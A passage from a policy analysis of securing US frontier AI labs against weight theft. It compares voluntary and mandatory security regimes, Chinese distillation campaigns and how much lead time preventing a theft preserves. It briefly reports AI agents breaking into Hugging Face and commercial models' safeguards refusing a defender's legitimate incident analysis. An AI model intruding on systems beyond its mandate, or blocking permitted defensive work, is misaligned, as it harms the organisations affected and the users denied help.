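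None of this would recover the weights. If the foreign state ran the model in its own data centers, no American provider could cut it off, and the review board could do little more than explain how the theft happened. A limit on how fast data could leave the server, one of RAND's SL4 measures, might have stopped the copying partway through. CAISI could include such a limit in the data center standards it is to develop under the AI Action Plan, but Egan's CNAS recommendations would not oblige the lab to adopt it.

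## Where others disagree about protecting AI labs

Few people argue against protecting AI labs from theft. They disagree about whether the government should require labs to improve their security, how much of the American lead over China better security would preserve, and what it would cost. Egan has responded directly to few of the people who hold other views, so readers have to infer her position on most of these disputes from her published work.

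### How binding should protection be?

Egan favors a more voluntary approach than many others in this debate. She initially treated compulsory reporting as a fallback, but by July 2026 she was asking for it outright. Neither position would require a lab to install a particular defense.

One argument for voluntary cooperation is that the government hasn't yet taken the easy steps. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a former OpenAI board member, listed several in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Company lawyers recommend limiting how much labs tell each other about attacks, in case that breaks antitrust law, and the Justice Department could issue guidance to reassure them. State employment laws may discourage labs from vetting and monitoring staff closely enough to catch spies.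 Slow security clearances can keep lab employees from seeing intelligence about threats to their own company. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a think-tank playbook, adds that the National Security Agency (NSA) could extend its existing industry partnerships to labs and data centers that want help detecting threats.

These steps would help labs that already want better security, but would do less to improve security at a lab that prefers to spend the money elsewhere. IFP (2025) called the industry's underinvestment in defenses against foreign states a market failure.

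At RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry groups had set these systems up because they believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The researchers then rated four ways of securing AI labs:

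| Approach | How it would work | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes high-risk developers meet standards, with inspections and penalties | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers meet standards in order to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry group sets standards and certifies companies that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
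| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and can draw on government intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgments, but the reasoning behind them is plausible. A government that can inspect a lab, try to break in and suspend its operations can demand more than one that relies on the lab's voluntary participation. Mitch and colleagues think government-enforced standards offer the best chance of stopping foreign states but would probably cost the industry the most.

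Egan's CNAS recommendations are closest to self-regulation with government help. The RAND researchers found that enforcement systems leave more gaps when the overseer, the security requirements, the checks on compliance or the means of enforcement are weak. Egan would strengthen CAISI as the overseer, and her reporting and whistleblower proposals would provide some checks on compliance. Proposals for requirements and enforcement appear instead in the 2024 paper on compute providers that she co-wrote.

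Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, proposed that Congress demand assurances that AI companies can protect their technology before the United States gives them energy, water, financing and relief from rules on construction, privacy and copyright. This would cover companies that don't sell to the government, but only while they want such help. Somebody would also have to judge whether a company's assurances were good enough.

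Lohn supports ordinary regulation too. Federal cybersecurity standards could borrow thresholds from California's SB 53, such as annual revenue of at least $500 million, so that they covered only companies able to afford them. If Congress won't pass such a law, Lohn says it "may be possible" for CISA to order AI companies to adopt defenses or at least report breaches. The Transportation Security Administration has issued cybersecurity orders to pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. However, Lohn describes CISA as understaffed after layoffs.

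Feldman, Xiao and Dagher instead appealed to the president in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security on November 30, 2026. They argued that Washington must treat lab security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. A president can usually act faster than Congress, but a successor can undo those actions, as Trump did when he rescinded Biden's order requiring labs to report how they protect their weights.

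The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, goes furthest. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated and require safety evaluations and secret weights for riskier ones. For the most dangerous models, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. The government would share the cost. Arnold thinks these labs resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies, and that disclosure rules like those Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed can't keep spies out.

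Arnold's evidence comes largely from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a way to work out a small model's architecture from its hardware's power use. These findings are worrying, but neither is a theft of frontier weights. The evidence of weak security has grown since Arnold wrote. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that intrusions can also start inside a lab. In *Out of Bounds*, Mehta (2026) saw the break-in as a sign of deep flaws in how frontier labs practice cybersecurity.

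Arnold's most persuasive point is that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. Egan and colleagues make nearly the same point about AI risks in general. They call a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks because defenses take time to develop, and they note that an ordinary federal rule can take two to three years. A mandatory fallback that starts only after voluntary security has failed would face both delays.

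Egan could reply that rules written too early might require the wrong defenses and slow American companies down, and that her proposed contingency plans would let officials act quickly once they had better evidence. This seems a good answer for reporting rules, which a lab could follow within weeks, but a weaker one for buildings and hardware.

Cooperation may already be less voluntary than Egan's plan assumes. A senior Pentagon official has vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic had already taken two leading models offline worldwide for 18 days. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for a middle option. Egan seems to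 address much the same problem with contingency plans that would match legal powers to particular emergencies in advance.

### Does guarding weights preserve a lead over China?

Toner described model weights as the secret that labs most need to protect, partly because a thief can modify a stolen model or build on it.

The known thefts, however, have been of things other than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding took files about Google's chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Dagher (2026) points out in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms also sell training data to Chinese labs. Nobody can rule out an unnoticed theft of weights, but China has clearly had several other ways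 to catch up.

Distillation is the most disputed of them. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. Toner accepted that such efforts probably helped but thought it unlikely that they were the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow so closely. A developer can use distillation for parts of training but can't copy a whole model that way. Toner also considers Chinese researchers innovative.

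In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI took a different view in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy, not a supplement to it. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens from American models, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. To avoid detection, they spread their requests across many providers and used gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

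The agencies may have had intelligence that Toner lacked. But their figures show how hard the companies tried, not how much their models improved. Toner says a frontier model is trained on trillions of words, so billions of tokens would probably be a small part of its training text. Well-chosen examples of reasoning can still matter more than their number suggests. Toner acknowledged that public information doesn't make clear how much distillation has contributed to China's progress.

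Stopping distillation is difficult. Lohn was unsure whether American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit it. Tighter limits on customers would block some legitimate business. Toner warned that a narrow focus on distillation could divert resources from detecting Chinese use of American AI for cyberattacks.

Lohn thinks China's AI companies are trying to get their models widely used rather than to build the most capable one, by giving away models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes. They have overtaken American companies in open-weight models, and even major American firms use these models, partly because a firm can run them on its own servers. Guarding American weights does not slow this strategy.

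Even so, Lohn thinks China has growing reasons to steal from AI labs. When he testified in April, Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have had to steal the model to find out what it could do. Labs also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws that their models have found, and a spy might want those lists as much as the weights.

A thief's supply of chips limits what they can do with stolen weights. Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips, and wants more money for the Commerce Department bureau that tracks them. Egan would probably agree with most of this, given her emphasis on computing power. Export controls and lab security should reinforce each other.

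### How much time does preventing a theft buy?

Suppose an American lab finishes a model on January 1, 2027. Lohn put the usual gap between American and Chinese models at about half a year, and IAPS put it at seven to eight months. If the gap is seven months, a Chinese company would have an equivalent model on August 1 without stealing it.

If spies copy the weights on January 1, China has the model at once, so preventing the theft would delay China by seven months. Preventing a theft on May 1 would delay it by only three months, and a theft after August 1 would gain China very little. In general, preventing a theft t months after the model is finished delays China by N − t months, so the delay is never more than N.

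Egan's premises imply a similar limit, because she too expects other models to match a new frontier capability quickly. She would presumably answer that even a few months are worth having if the government uses them to prepare. By that reasoning, lab security is more valuable if officials already know what the model can do, and her proposals for CAISI are meant to give them that knowledge.

The security has to hold for every new model, because a spy with lasting access could copy each one as it appeared and keep the lead close to zero. Keeping that spy out preserves a lead of about N months but doesn't lengthen it. Closing off several of distillation, smuggling and theft together might lengthen it, because the present lead already reflects whatever those routes have contributed.

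The calculation also assumes that competitors could start learning from the model the day it was finished. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* identifies the theft of unreleased models as the real risk. If the lab didn't release its January model until April 1, and the Chinese company needed seven months from then, it would not match the model until November 1. Stealing the model on January 1 would then gain the company ten months instead of seven.

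Thieves other than China could also target the labs. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* mentions threats to American AI infrastructure from other states, criminals and terrorists. A criminal group that can't train a frontier model would otherwise have to wait until somebody published an open-weight equivalent, so a theft might give it dangerous abilities much more than seven months sooner. A government would at least have some reason to keep a stolen model to itself.

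Finally, a thief could use the stolen model for AI research. That would help the thief match the next American model sooner, so one theft could shorten the United States' lead on later models as well.

### What does strict security cost?

Safety researchers often need wide access to a lab's best model, because much of their work is training it in different ways and looking for failures. Strict security limits that access, so researchers might have to wait for approval before each experiment, and teams would see less of one another's results. Limits on data leaving the servers would be especially awkward for people studying a model's inner workings, since their results can reveal a lot about the weights.

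Such measures would also slow work on making models more capable, so a lab that adopted them could fall behind competitors that did not. The size of the slowdown is hard to estimate, but most of it should come from RAND's higher security levels, since basic measures like multifactor authentication cause little delay.

Rules about staff can have another drawback. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the June order required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic suspended access for all customers to avoid the difficulties of complying. Toner and Lohn both regard foreign researchers as an American strength. Toner would therefore restrict particular people who should not have access to sensitive secrets and closely monitor those who do, without broad measures against immigrants.

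Security can also reduce outside scrutiny. RUSI found that as models become more sophisticated, independent evaluators will need more access to help developers find weaknesses. A lab worried about spies has a reason to give them less. RUSI also objects that the June executive order uses a classified threshold to decide which models the government previews, so outsiders can't examine the criteria. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives regulators access under published law.

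Toner has a fairly convincing answer to part of this problem. The public and the government mostly need test results, the goals a developer trains its model to follow, and the developer's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient. Little of that overlaps with the architectures and training methods that competitors want. When information is sensitive, an auditor can examine it inside the company's facilities under a nondisclosure agreement.

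Egan's published views are similar, though they put more emphasis on informing the government than the public. Egan and colleagues want the government to prepare mandatory testing that involves third parties as well as the companies and federal experts. They also argue that transparency would help persuade other countries to trust American AI. That would be hard to reconcile with a security policy that shut evaluators out.

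RUSI objects more broadly to what security scholars call securitization, in which officials describe an issue as an existential threat and a small group then makes decisions outside ordinary politics. RUSI worries that this focuses attention on closed frontier models at the expense of open-weight models and basic problems such as phishing and poor access controls. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets, without needing to steal any weights.

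Allies may also react badly. RUSI expects countries that fear losing access to American models to build their own or turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones. This would hurt Egan's aim of getting other countries to adopt American AI, so she has reason to want strong protection for weights without sudden restrictions on customers in friendly countries. The CNAS report recommends working with allies on common policies toward AI risks.

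Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, objects to treating the competition as zero-sum. Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests. It then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A ban on Chinese models would have denied an American company a tool it needed during an attack.

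The incident is a good argument against such a ban, but it has little bearing on whether American labs should guard their weights, since Hugging Face needed a model that would answer its questions and didn't need it to be stolen. Egan's case depends more than Sherman's on keeping ahead of China, but Egan and colleagues also recommend that the United States work with other countries, including adversaries, on how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.
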